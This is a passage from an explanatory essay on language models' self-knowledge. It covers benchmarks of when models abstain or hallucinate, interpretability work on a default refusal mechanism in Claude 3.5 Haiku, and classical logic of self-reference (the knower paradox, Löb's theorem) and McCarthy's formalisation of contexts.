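| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

The model o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had some knowledge that it didn't show when it abstained, a drawback of abstaining that accuracy does measure correctly.

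A web summary of OpenAI's 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. This is true, but a model that always abstains also makes no errors, so the difficulty is abstaining on the right questions. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, connects this difficulty with a 2024 theorem by Bastounis and colleagues. They considered a system that always answers and whose correct answers stay correct when a question is reworded. They proved that it must be wrong infinitely often on some classes of problem, including one in basic arithmetic, unless it implicitly computes when to say "I don't know". Ravikumar does not claim that current models reason that consistently, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

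There is also some evidence that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining. As Ravikumar reports, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer, for instance because necessary information is missing. Reasoning training reduced correct abstention by 24% on average, but this average comes from only two pairs of models and may not hold for others. The result fits the incentive argument, since such training typically rewards a correct final answer and does not reward declining.

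### How often models abstain in late 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models had to answer from memory. The prompt told them to answer only if they were confident, and that abstaining was better than a wrong answer.

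Another model sorts the answers into four classes. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place, and "24.8" counts as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If c, p and i are the numbers of answers in these classes, and a is the number of abstentions, then:

- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so its threshold for answering is 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. Apart from partially correct answers, it equals 100% minus the negative introspection rate.

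When the benchmark appeared in late 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, at 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%.

Scores have risen a great deal since then, although version 1.1 of October 2026 dropped questions that had become too easy. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon with 11%.

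The published figures determine the rest of this table, up to rounding.

| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, rarely admits ignorance. On questions it can't get right, it gives a wrong answer more than two-thirds of the time, even though the prompt discourages this. But a model can admit ignorance more often and still be accurate. Carbon gets most questions right and seldom gives a wrong answer.

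Which model is more useful depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 leads by 68 to 59, but with a penalty of 3, Carbon leads by 45 to 2. The prompt didn't mention a penalty, and either model might behave differently if it did.

A low hallucination rate also doesn't show that a model abstains on the right questions. If a model declines a question it could have answered, its accuracy and hallucination rate both fall. Argon's net score is below the top three, which means it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. It may have abstained on some questions it could have answered, as GPT-5-mini did.

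Kalai and colleagues wanted the main leaderboards to change, because a separate hallucination test has little influence on which models developers release. This has begun to happen. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight in the firm's overall index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate a 5% weight. For a model with Carbon's rates, one more guess raises the index only if it has about a 58% chance or better of being right.

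### Stated confidence and a human comparison

AA-Omniscience records only whether a model answers. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to state a probability with each answer. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, which they kept private, on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

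Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. One human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 because it was often highly confident in wrong answers.

The human result means little because it comes from a single person, who could use the internet but had only a minute for each question, so it partly measures how fast that person could look things up. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its score equals that of Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. Several reasonably accurate models did worse than honest guessing, which is stronger evidence that accurate models can be poorly calibrated.

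On the unknowable questions, the best models usually stated 25% confidence, although they guessed right more often than that. They apparently detected that the answer was unavailable but did not account for some options being more plausible than others. This error does little harm because it makes the model too cautious. More reasoning improved the scores in the GPT-5 family from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, with no further gain at high effort (0.121). This improvement is consistent with the AbstentionBench result, because a model can estimate its chances well on an answerable question and still fail to detect that another question lacks information.

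### Following a stated rule

Kalai and colleagues proposed that evaluators state the scoring rule in the question, including the penalty for a wrong answer. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models abstained more often as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by abstaining from every question.

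The researchers also tested a simple remedy in which the model answered each question twice, compared the answers and abstained if they disagreed. Without a stated rule, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the rule stated, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty, though at a penalty of 0 the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The comparison can't catch a settled false belief, because the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

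A rise in abstention does not show that a model is applying the confidence threshold in its prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion weights. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the mention of abstaining rather than to the threshold.

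Moon also checked for questions that a model declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one. A model that follows the rule with fixed beliefs will never do this. Without the extra line, some versions did so on up to 40% of the questions.

Poor self-knowledge cannot fully explain these failures, because the models hardly used the right probability even when they were given it. In another test, Moon told them how likely a candidate answer was to be right and asked whether to give it. If the probability was 80%, for instance, they should have answered at a threshold of 50% and abstained at a threshold of 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching exactly as the rule requires, they averaged 0.037.

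These models are far smaller than the ones Kalai and colleagues tested, which did respond to the threshold. But larger models can misapply it too. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even though the instructions set the threshold at only 10%.

A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model, by showing an answer only if a separate score exceeds t. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared two such scores for Qwen3-14B, an open model. One was P(True), calibrated on a sample of questions. The other came from a copy of the model trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the trained copy's score let through answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. P(True) let through answers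 to 20.2% of questions, of which 23.0% were wrong.

On a second collection, NQ-Open, the same selector did better than P(True) but worse than abstaining on every question. Moon found a similar problem when he calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to another dataset. Terven and colleagues also tried to train the model itself to abstain, using rewards that depended on the threshold, but found no consistent gain. Their training runs were small, so longer ones might succeed.

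### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The studies so far measure when models abstain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers looked for the mechanism behind abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They decomposed the model's activations into features and traced how these strengthen or weaken one another. Features are patterns that each tend to appear with a recognisable concept.

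"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a group of features that promote replies such as "I can't answer that" and are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress these refusal features. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognises the name and answers "basketball". It declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, because the refusal features stay active.

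To test this account, the researchers artificially strengthened the features for familiar names while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then answered that he plays chess. This is good evidence that the features help determine whether the model refuses, although the method captures only part of what the network computes.

The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had suppressed the refusal, and the model produced a plausible title. The model declined when asked the same about a less well-known researcher.

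This resembles default reasoning in logic-based AI, where a program concludes that Tweety the bird flies unless it has information that he is a penguin. Similarly, Haiku defaults to "can't answer" unless the name is familiar. This default is safer than the closed-world assumption, because an unfamiliar name leads Haiku to answer "I don't know", whereas a database program that makes the assumption would answer "no".

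The exception causes the problem, because the model should drop the refusal only if it has the answer, and familiarity with a name is merely a sign that it might. EPILOG's rule about wings avoided this mistake by requiring a major body part as well as a familiar animal. Haiku apparently needs a similar second condition that depends on what the user wants to know about the person.

A designer can repair a logical default by rewriting its exception. Haiku's exception emerged in training, and its effect depends on how strongly the opposing features are active, so a half-familiar name may or may not override the default. Developers would have to change the exception through more training or by intervening in the activations, and neither method guarantees that the model will decline exactly when it lacks the fact.

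### Estimates and proofs of ignorance

When Perlis's program concludes that it does not know whether Gorbachev is seated, it is correct as long as its axioms are consistent. A perfectly calibrated model that gives itself a 10% chance of answering each of a hundred questions correctly can still answer about ten of them, and its estimates don't distinguish those ten from the rest. The model can use such an estimate to decide whether to look something up, but it can't conclude from it that it does not know the answer.

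The proof also remains valid whatever the program is asked next. Calibration depends on the mix of questions, as the tests on TriviaQA and other datasets show, so a developer has to check it again whenever users start asking about something different. But a model can give an estimate for almost any question in ordinary language, while Perlis needed five axioms and a suitable reinterpretation to prove that a program did not know one man's posture.

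Finally, Perlis's conclusion is about the program's own axioms, whereas a confidence estimate may be about the question. A model asked about a village can be well calibrated even if it judges only by how obscure the village sounds. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) rose when they added a relevant document to the prompt, so it does not depend only on the question. But anyone reading the same prompt would also have expected the document to help.

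## Paradoxes of self-reference

When Perlis's program concludes that it does not know whether Gorbachev is seated, it makes a statement about one of its own sentences. To do this, it needs names for its sentences, such as those Haas forms with quotation marks. But a program that can name its own sentences can also form sentences that refer to themselves. Combined with a few modest principles about knowledge, these sentences lead to a contradiction.

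Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, argued that a common-sense reasoner cannot do without this ability. It should be able to believe, for instance, that one of its beliefs is false:

∃x (Bel(x) ∧ ¬True(x))

The variable x ranges over sentences, including this one. *Non-Classical Knowledge* (Jerzak 2017) gives another everyday example: "Anything that Sally knows, John knows too".

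Suppose a program numbers its sentences, and sentence 17 is "I know that sentence 17 is false". Its designer could delete sentence 17, but any language with enough arithmetic contains others like it, because numbers can serve as codes for sentences. The fixed-point lemma, implicit in Gödel's 1931 work, guarantees that for any property P the language can express, there is a sentence D for which the program can prove D ↔ P('D').

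### The knower

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the paradox of the knower in 1960. They started from a puzzle about a teacher who announces a test on a day the students cannot know beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes how they treated the announcement as a sentence about itself and then reduced the number of possible days to zero, which left a sentence that means "someone knows that this sentence is false".

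Let K('A') mean that the program knows sentence A. Ghari (2014), in *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test*, lists the three principles that the paradox needs:

- Truth: K('A') → A. Whatever the program knows is true.
- Known truth: K('K('A') → A'). The program knows every instance of the truth principle.
- Closure: if the program knows A, and B is derivable from A, then it knows B.

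The contradiction takes seven lines:

1. D ↔ K('¬D'), by the fixed-point lemma.
2. K('¬D') → ¬D, by truth.
3. ¬D. If D were true, line 1 would give K('¬D'), and line 2 would then give ¬D.
4. K('K('¬D') → ¬D'), by known truth. The program knows line 2.
5. ¬D is derivable from line 2, since line 3 used nothing else except line 1, which is a theorem of arithmetic.
6. K('¬D'), by closure from lines 4 and 5.
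7. D, from lines 1 and 6. This contradicts line 3.

The argument uses closure only once, for a very short derivation. *The surprise examination or unexpected hanging paradox* points out that the program only needs to know the conclusion of one particular proof that someone has written out. Closure may look like the weakest principle because nobody knows everything that follows from what they know, but the argument does not require the program to know that much.

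In 1963 Montague derived a contradiction from the truth principle and a single rule, that the program knows whatever it can prove. The contradiction comes from the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If the program knew it, the sentence would be true, so the program would not know it. The program therefore does not know it, which is what the sentence means. But the program has now proved the sentence, so by Montague's rule it knows the sentence.

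According to Jerzak, nobody seriously considers giving up the truth principle, so philosophers have argued about the other two. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) shows, for a simple version of the paradox, that weakening known truth restores consistency. Whatever the program knows is then still true, but the program does not know this in every case. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) defends this option with Gödel's idea that mathematicians might learn from empirical evidence, and not from mathematics itself, that mathematics is sound.

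### The believer

Beliefs can be false, so one might expect belief to escape the paradox. Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that it does not. As Perlis states the result, it concerns an agent that believes a suitable theory of arithmetic and meets four conditions:

- If it believes A, it believes that it believes A.
- For every A, it believes "if I believe A, then A".
- It believes every logically valid sentence.
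- If it believes A and "if A then B", it believes B.

Such an agent believes every sentence, including "0 = 1".

Moore's ideal agent meets all four conditions, since every stable set contains Bp → p. His logic is consistent only because its language has no names for sentences. Perlis has a shorter argument against agents with perfect introspection, using the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". The medieval philosopher John Buridan had already discussed a version of this sentence. If the agent believes the sentence, then by positive introspection it believes that it believes the sentence, which contradicts the sentence. If the agent does not believe the sentence, then by negative introspection it believes that it does not. But that is what the sentence means, so the agent believes it after all. No consistent agent that can form this sentence and draw these conclusions can have perfect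 introspection.

### Löb's theorem

Thomason's result follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If □A means "I can prove A", the theorem is:

□(□A → A) → □A

If a system can prove "if I can prove A, then A", it can prove A. According to Ahrenbach, proving this result requires self-referential sentences, closure, positive introspection, and the rule that if a system has proved something, it can also prove that it has proved it.

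Let A be "the bridge is safe", and suppose a program has proved "if I can prove that the bridge is safe, it is safe". The fixed-point lemma supplies a sentence C that is equivalent to "if I can prove C, the bridge is safe". The program can now reason as follows:

1. If it can prove C, it can also prove that it can prove C.
2. From those two proofs it can derive that the bridge is safe. So if it can prove C, it can prove that the bridge is safe.
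3. By the assumption, it follows that if it can prove C, the bridge *is* safe.
4. Line 3 is equivalent to C, so the program has now proved C.
5. It can therefore prove C, and by line 3 the bridge is safe.

The program has certified the bridge as safe without any information about it. In Moore's logic, an agent with the premise "if I believe the bridge is safe, it is safe" could still decline to believe that the bridge was safe, but this program has to accept that it is. C resembles the sentence in Curry's paradox, "If this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) uses that sentence to "prove" that Santa Claus exists.

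By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if I can prove A, then A" only when it can already prove A. If it could prove this for "0 = 1", it could prove that 0 = 1. So a reasoner cannot in general prove that its own proofs are sound, even if they all are. Its designer can add this claim as an axiom, but the result is a stronger system with new proofs that the axiom doesn't cover. In Perlis's words, the program gets a picture of "what it *was*, not what it *is*". Researchers who study self-modifying AI call this problem the Löbian obstacle. It matters to them because such a system may need to trust a successor that reasons by the same rules.

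J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, and Penrose later, that Gödel's work shows people can do what no machine can. McCarthy replied that a program can also construct the true sentence that its previous system cannot prove, and so obtain a new system. He also observed that Penrose reasoned about theories in general and drew nonmonotonic conclusions, but implicitly denied machines both kinds of reasoning.

### What each escape costs

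Montague's remedy was modal logic, where K is an operator attached to a formula. Since no formula can contain itself, nobody can write D. But ordinary modal logic has no variables for sentences, so it cannot express "Anything that Sally knows, John knows too". In *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*, Bolander similarly writes that AI researchers preferred predicates because these let an agent express stronger beliefs about itself.

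The philosopher Hilary Putnam also held that operators avoid the paradox, but Grim (1993) challenged this "current wisdom". Perlis had shown that modal logic loses its advantage once it can express substitution. In one of his examples, the operator Sub(P, Q, A) asserts the result of replacing every A in P except the last with Q. Consider this formula:

Sub(¬Sub(P, P, P), ¬Sub(P, P, P), P)

Carrying out the substitution gives:

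¬Sub(¬Sub(P, P, P), ¬Sub(P, P, P), P)

The formula is equivalent to its own negation. So modal logic is safe because it cannot express substitution, not because operators are safer than predicates.

Another way to avoid paradox is a hierarchy, in which statements about one level of language or knowledge belong to the next level up. In a working note, *axiomatizing knowledge using consistency* (1981), McCarthy numbered the levels of knowledge. The program knows at level 2 that its level-1 knowledge is true, at level 3 that its level-2 knowledge is true, and so on. Let D mean "I know at level 1 that D is false". The program can refute D, but only by using the principle that its level-1 knowledge is true, which it knows at level 2. It therefore knows at level 2 that D is false. D is about level-1 knowledge, so this does not make D true, and there is no contradiction.

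McCarthy bet that these axioms were consistent but did not know how to prove it. He conceded that the hierarchy corresponds to nothing in common-sense psychology. He suggested instead that a program could assume by default that it knows each instance of the truth principle, and withdraw the instances that lead to contradiction. Ten days later he added that everything seems much more complicated when reasoning about someone who reasons nonmonotonically.

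Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque (1986) kept knowledge as a predicate but applied the principles only to sentences that have a counterpart in modal logic. They proved that the restricted principles are consistent. D remains in the language, but the truth principle no longer covers it, so line 2 of the paradox fails. The restriction also excludes harmless sentences. For example, if the program knows that John knows everything Sally knows, it cannot use the truth principle to conclude that this is true.

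Perlis restricted truth instead. Alfred Tarski had shown that the obvious schema, True('A') ↔ A, leads to contradiction in any reasonably expressive language. Perlis used a cautious version based on work by Paul Gilmore and Saul Kripke, which first changes each "it is not true that …" inside A to "it is true that not …". In his theory STAT, believing a sentence means being able to prove it, and knowledge is true belief. The program can prove "I do not know this sentence" and therefore believes it. It cannot prove that the sentence is true, which is a drawback of the theory but also keeps the program from concluding that it knows the sentence. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) also combines a truth predicate with a single knowledge predicate that applies to every sentence.

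STAT is still subject to Löb's theorem. A program might have good reason to believe "if I believe I have an older brother, I have one", but STAT can prove this only if it can prove that the brother exists. Perlis's other theory, DYNA, allows such beliefs and also Moore's original premise, "if I have an older brother, I believe that I do". However, it allows them only for facts that do not involve belief, so the program cannot apply them to its beliefs about its beliefs. Perlis left open how far one theory could combine the advantages of both.

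Jerzak keeps all three principles and changes the logic. A sentence can have the value 0, ½ or 1, and paradoxical sentences get ½. If a supposition leads to a contradiction, its value may be ½ rather than 0, so we can no longer conclude that its negation holds, which blocks line 3. But in the basic logic Jerzak starts from, even "if A, then A" can fail to have the value 1. He argues that the change is worth making for knowledge expressed in ordinary language, but that whether it is worth making for mathematical knowledge depends on unresolved questions about what people could in principle prove.

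### Probabilities and weaker introspection

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, replaces proof with probability. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day. The probabilities work like prices for bets, and the algorithm sets them so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

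Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an algorithm learns about its own probabilities. If it keeps assigning 70% to the sentences in some easily computed sequence, it eventually becomes almost certain that its probability for each day's sentence is between 69% and 71%. They also considered the sentence "today I give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the probability stayed at 40%, the sentence would be true every day and a trader could profit by buying it, and if it stayed at 60%, the sentence would be false and a trader could profit by selling it. The probability therefore converges to 50%. These guarantees hold only in the limit, so a user cannot infer from them how accurate the algorithm is on any given day. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

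Ahrenbach's "Löb-safe" logics (2024) drop positive introspection for both knowledge and belief. The agent's knowledge is true and its beliefs are consistent. In the stronger of the two logics, an agent that believes something does not also believe that it doesn't know it. This condition is weaker than requiring the agent to believe that it does know it, which would bring positive introspection back.

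Dropping positive introspection blocks the proof of Löb's theorem but not Montague's argument, which does not use positive introspection. Ahrenbach keeps the truth principle and the rule that the agent knows whatever it can prove. He also insists that a logic for human-like agents must include self-referential sentences, and Ghari shows that the two principles are inconsistent in a modal logic with such sentences. Ahrenbach's account of knowledge is therefore still open to the knower paradox. Montague's argument does not affect Ahrenbach's account of belief, because beliefs need not be true.

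### Why language models escape the theorems

To apply these theorems to a language model, one has to decide what counts as its knowledge. The simplest choice is to let K('A') mean that the model asserts A when asked. The truth principle then fails because models assert falsehoods, and closure fails too, as the reversal curse shows.

Thomason's theorem requires that beliefs be closed under logical consequence and include every valid sentence, though they need not be true. No language model asserts every valid sentence. A model may also assert A in one conversation and ¬A in another without asserting everything, because it does not produce its answers by deriving all the consequences of what it has asserted. The theorems, as stated, therefore do not apply to language models.

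Models escape the paradoxes because they fall short of the ideal, and that is no reason to trust their reports about themselves. The theorems do apply to a formal proof checker that a model uses. If the checker's logic is consistent and includes arithmetic, the model cannot use the checker to prove that everything the checker accepts is true.

### A prediction that defeats itself

One limit on self-knowledge does not depend on any principle about knowledge. Suppose someone instructs a system to announce whether its next answer will be "yes" or "no", and then to give the opposite answer. If the system follows the instruction, its announcement will be false.

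| Announcement | Answer if the system obeys | Was the announcement correct? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no |

A system that follows the instruction always announces the wrong answer, however well it knows itself. In 1979 McCarthy used the same idea to argue that a program cannot predict its own actions faster than it performs them.

The instruction is a function f that turns an announcement a into an answer f(a), and an announcement is correct when f(a) = a. For the function in the table, no announcement is correct. But if the system instead announces a probability q of answering "yes", and then answers "yes" with probability 1 − q, an announcement of 50% is correct. Some correct announcement exists whenever the probability of "yes" depends continuously on q. If that probability jumps, there may be none, as when the system must answer "yes" if q is below 50% and "no" otherwise.

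The limit in the table applies to what the system announces, not to what it can know. A language model could write in its private reasoning that it will announce "yes" and then answer "no", and it would be right. Anyone who hears the announcement and knows the instruction can also predict the answer. If the instruction depended instead on what the system believed about its answer, even a private prediction would fail. An outsider could still predict correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that someone who monitors your opinions can work out whether Buridan's sentence is true.

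In 1964 the philosopher Michael Scriven used a similar idea to argue that not every event is predictable. He imagined a Predictor with all the data and computing power needed to foresee people's choices, and an Avoider who has the same resources and wants to do the opposite of what Predictor expects. Avoider repeats Predictor's calculation, then does something else. David Lewis and Jane Richardson objected that Predictor and Avoider may each have enough time to finish their calculations against a given opponent, but may not both have enough time against each other. Their objection does not affect the example in the table, because the system only has to reverse an announcement it has already made.

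Few users give a model such an instruction, but a language model's announcement can influence its answer without one, because the announcement becomes part of the text from which the model computes the answer. The announcement may also make a prediction come true that would otherwise have been false. An evaluator should therefore keep the prediction and the test in separate conversations.

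## Truth relative to a context

McCarthy tried to avoid the paradox of the knower with a hierarchy in which every piece of knowledge has a level number. He later worked on a more general way to label a sentence, by the context in which it is true. "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories. In the context of U.S. legal history, "Holmes" means Oliver Wendell Holmes, so that sentence is false and "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice" is true.

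*Notes on Formalizing Context* (McCarthy 1993) uses ist(c, p) to mean that proposition p is true in context c, and value(c, e) to mean the value of expression e in c. The context c is an object with a name, so a program can use general rules about contexts just as it can about people or telephone numbers. For example, "Holmes" refers to the detective Sherlock Holmes in the stories and to the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes in legal history. The number of Holmes's wives is 0 in the stories and 1 in legal history. His mother's maiden name is Jackson in legal history, and would be even if nobody today knew it, but it has no value in the stories. "I don't know" is therefore a reasonable answer when asked for the judge's mother's maiden name, but it is misleading for the detective's mother because there is no name to find out.

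### Entering, leaving and lifting

Every sentence of the form ist(c, p) belongs to some outer context, which McCarthy called c0. A program that has ist(c, p) in c0 can enter c and use p there as an ordinary premise. If it derives q, it can leave c and record ist(c, q) in c0. For example, it might enter the context of the Holmes stories with the premises that Holmes lives in Baker Street and that Baker Street is in London. It can then record in c0 that Holmes lives in London in the stories, which implies nothing about who lives in the real city.

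Reasoning within a context is like assuming something in a proof, drawing a conclusion, and then stating that the conclusion follows from the assumption. But a context also determines what words mean, and it may contain more assumptions than anyone can list, as a conversation does.

A *lifting* rule translates information from one context into the terms of another. McCarthy gives the example of a wire in a microwave oven. In the wire's own context, the only fact is whether the signal is 0 or 1. A lifting rule states that the signal is 0 exactly when the oven door is open, so the rest of the system can use the signal as information about the door.

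His main practical example concerns two databases that list prices for the same jet engines. One belongs to the manufacturer, General Electric (GE), and the other to the Air Force, and they make different assumptions about spare parts and warranties. McCarthy and Saša Buvač later worked a version with numbers, with the Navy as the customer, in their chapter of Aliseda, van Glabbeek and Westerstahl's *Computing Natural Language* (1998). GE's price is for the engine alone, whereas the Navy's includes spare parts and a warranty. The program relates the two in a third context, cps, where "ps" stands for problem solving:

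1. In GE's context, the engine costs $3,600,000, a set of fan blades $5,000 and a two-year warranty $6,000.
2. The program leaves GE's context and records these figures in cps as GE's prices.
3. A lifting rule in cps states that the Navy's price for any item x is GE-price(x) + GE-price(spares(cNavy, x)) + GE-price(warranty(cNavy, x)).
4. Two further facts in cps state that the Navy's spares for this engine are the fan blades and that its warranty is the two-year one.
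5. The program adds the three figures, enters the Navy's context and concludes that the engine's price is $3,611,000.

The two databases now give different prices for one engine without contradicting each other. The program can use the logic to translate between them, but the facts in step 4 would probably be in neither database, so somebody would have to look them up in a manual. In this version, the Air Force's price also includes inventory costs. If those costs aren't known exactly, the program can calculate only rough bounds.

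### Stepping outside one's own beliefs

A program that believes p without qualification is already in a context, even if it has not named that context. McCarthy let such a program name the context c0 and infer ist(c0, p) in a new outer context, c−1. He called this step transcendence, and a program can repeat it indefinitely.

McCarthy acknowledged that this step is pointless by itself, because it only produces more elaborate versions of the old sentences. It becomes useful when the program can drop an assumption in c−1 that it made in c0. For example, when we say that one object is "on" or "above" another, we may be assuming gravity. People imagined weightlessness long before anyone travelled in space, but it wasn't easy. Jules Verne thought that travellers to the Moon would feel a pull towards the Earth until a turning point, and then towards the Moon.

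Transcendence also counts as introspection by McCarthy's 1979 definition, because the program forms beliefs about its own mental state. He suggested that everything true in c0 could become a single object, truths(c0), in c−1. The program could then reason about its whole present state of mind, which was the most ambitious kind of self-observation listed in his review of Penrose. The 1993 notes describe transcendence as a way to formalise some of people's ability to make assertions about their own thoughts.

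McCarthy also wanted the outer context to hold the program's reasons. The program would record there that it believes George Bush is President because the day's news called him that. To reason with this belief, it would enter an inner context that contains only "George Bush is President". Any conclusion it brought back to the outer context would acquire a pedigree, a record of the reasons for it.

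None of this was a working program. McCarthy thought stepping outside the outermost context would require principles linking "p is true" to p, and unrestricted principles of that kind lead to the paradoxes Tarski found. He called the question of when a system should take this step "entirely an open subject".

### Pat's dinner

In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, McCarthy used a context to represent what one person is aware of:

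Ist(Awareness(Pat), Intend(I, Mod(At(Home), Eat(Dinner))))

Awareness(Pat) is a context, and Mod adds "at home" to the act of eating dinner. The formula means that "I intend to eat dinner at home" is true in the context of Pat's awareness. McCarthy thought "I" was appropriate there because the context belongs to Pat. He used Pat's name instead in a formula for predicting Pat's actions from outside, which means that if Pat intends to do something and nothing abnormal happens, Pat will later do it. To get from the first formula to the second, a program needs a lifting rule that replaces "I" with "Pat".

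The philosopher John Perry, in another chapter of *Computing Natural Language*, treats "I" as the clearest case of a word whose reference depends only on who is speaking. If several German teenagers answer "Ich!" when someone offers sauerkraut, each refers to herself. The reference of "that man", unlike that of "I", also depends on whom the speaker means to point out.

### Cyc and the missing definition

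R. V. Guha wrote his 1991 Stanford thesis on contexts and built them into Cyc, a very large hand-written knowledge base of common sense. In *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (1998), Lenat, who led the project, explains why Cyc needed them. By 1989 it had more than 100,000 rules, and fitting them all into one "flat" world had become hard. The team divided them among hundreds of contexts, which Guha called microtheories. The Cyc glossary entry *Microtheory* defines one as a group of assertions that share a set of assumptions.

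Lenat judged this first attempt inadequate. Lifting took so much computation that the team allowed only trivial cases of it. This left little reason to write out each context's assumptions, so people rarely did. Someone could enter "if P then Q" in one context and P in another, then ask about Q in a third and get no answer, because the system couldn't import both statements there. Lenat proposed replacing named contexts with regions of a twelve-dimensional space, whose dimensions included time, place, culture and topic.

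Fausto Giunchiglia took a different approach, in which each context has its own language, axioms and rules of inference, and "bridge rules" carry conclusions between contexts (Akman and Surav, 1997, *The Use of Situation Theory in Context Modeling*). He and Chiara Ghidini later gave this approach a theory of meaning called local-models semantics. Each context has its own models, which are the possible states of affairs as its vocabulary describes them, and a compatibility relation excludes combinations of models from different contexts that cannot occur together. For example, suppose two people look into a glass box from opposite sides. A ball on the left for one is on the right for the other, so descriptions that both put it on the left are incompatible. Neither description has to cover the whole box, and no outer context has to contain both.

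Akman and Surav also note that McCarthy never defined a context. He replied that asking what a context is is like asking what an element of a group is. In algebra, a group is any collection with an operation that obeys a few axioms, so its elements may be numbers, rotations or anything else. McCarthy expected "context" to appear in useful axioms without ever having an exact definition. His reply works less well for contexts than for groups, because mathematicians agree on the axioms for groups, while McCarthy called his own formulas tentative and warned that those for different applications were not always compatible.

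In *Context Mereology*, Hayes (2007) shows that the choice of axioms affects which kinds of context a logic fits. He reads ist(c, p) as "p is true throughout c", which suits periods of time. But someone who was in seven states on April 30 was not in any of them throughout the day, so saying that they were in one of those states that day requires a weaker notion, "true at some point in c". Hayes also assumes that no context makes both p and ¬p true. Cyc required this of its microtheories, but a person's beliefs or a long document may well contain contradictions, and ordinary logic then allows a program that enters the context to derive anything. Hayes thought his account fitted beliefs less well than time. Language models pose the same problem, because the text in a prompt may be inconsistent.

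### A belief the user holds

If a user writes "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", the answer is yes, even if p is false. In McCarthy's notation, the question is whether ist(Belief(User), p) holds, which doesn't depend on whether p is true in the outer context.

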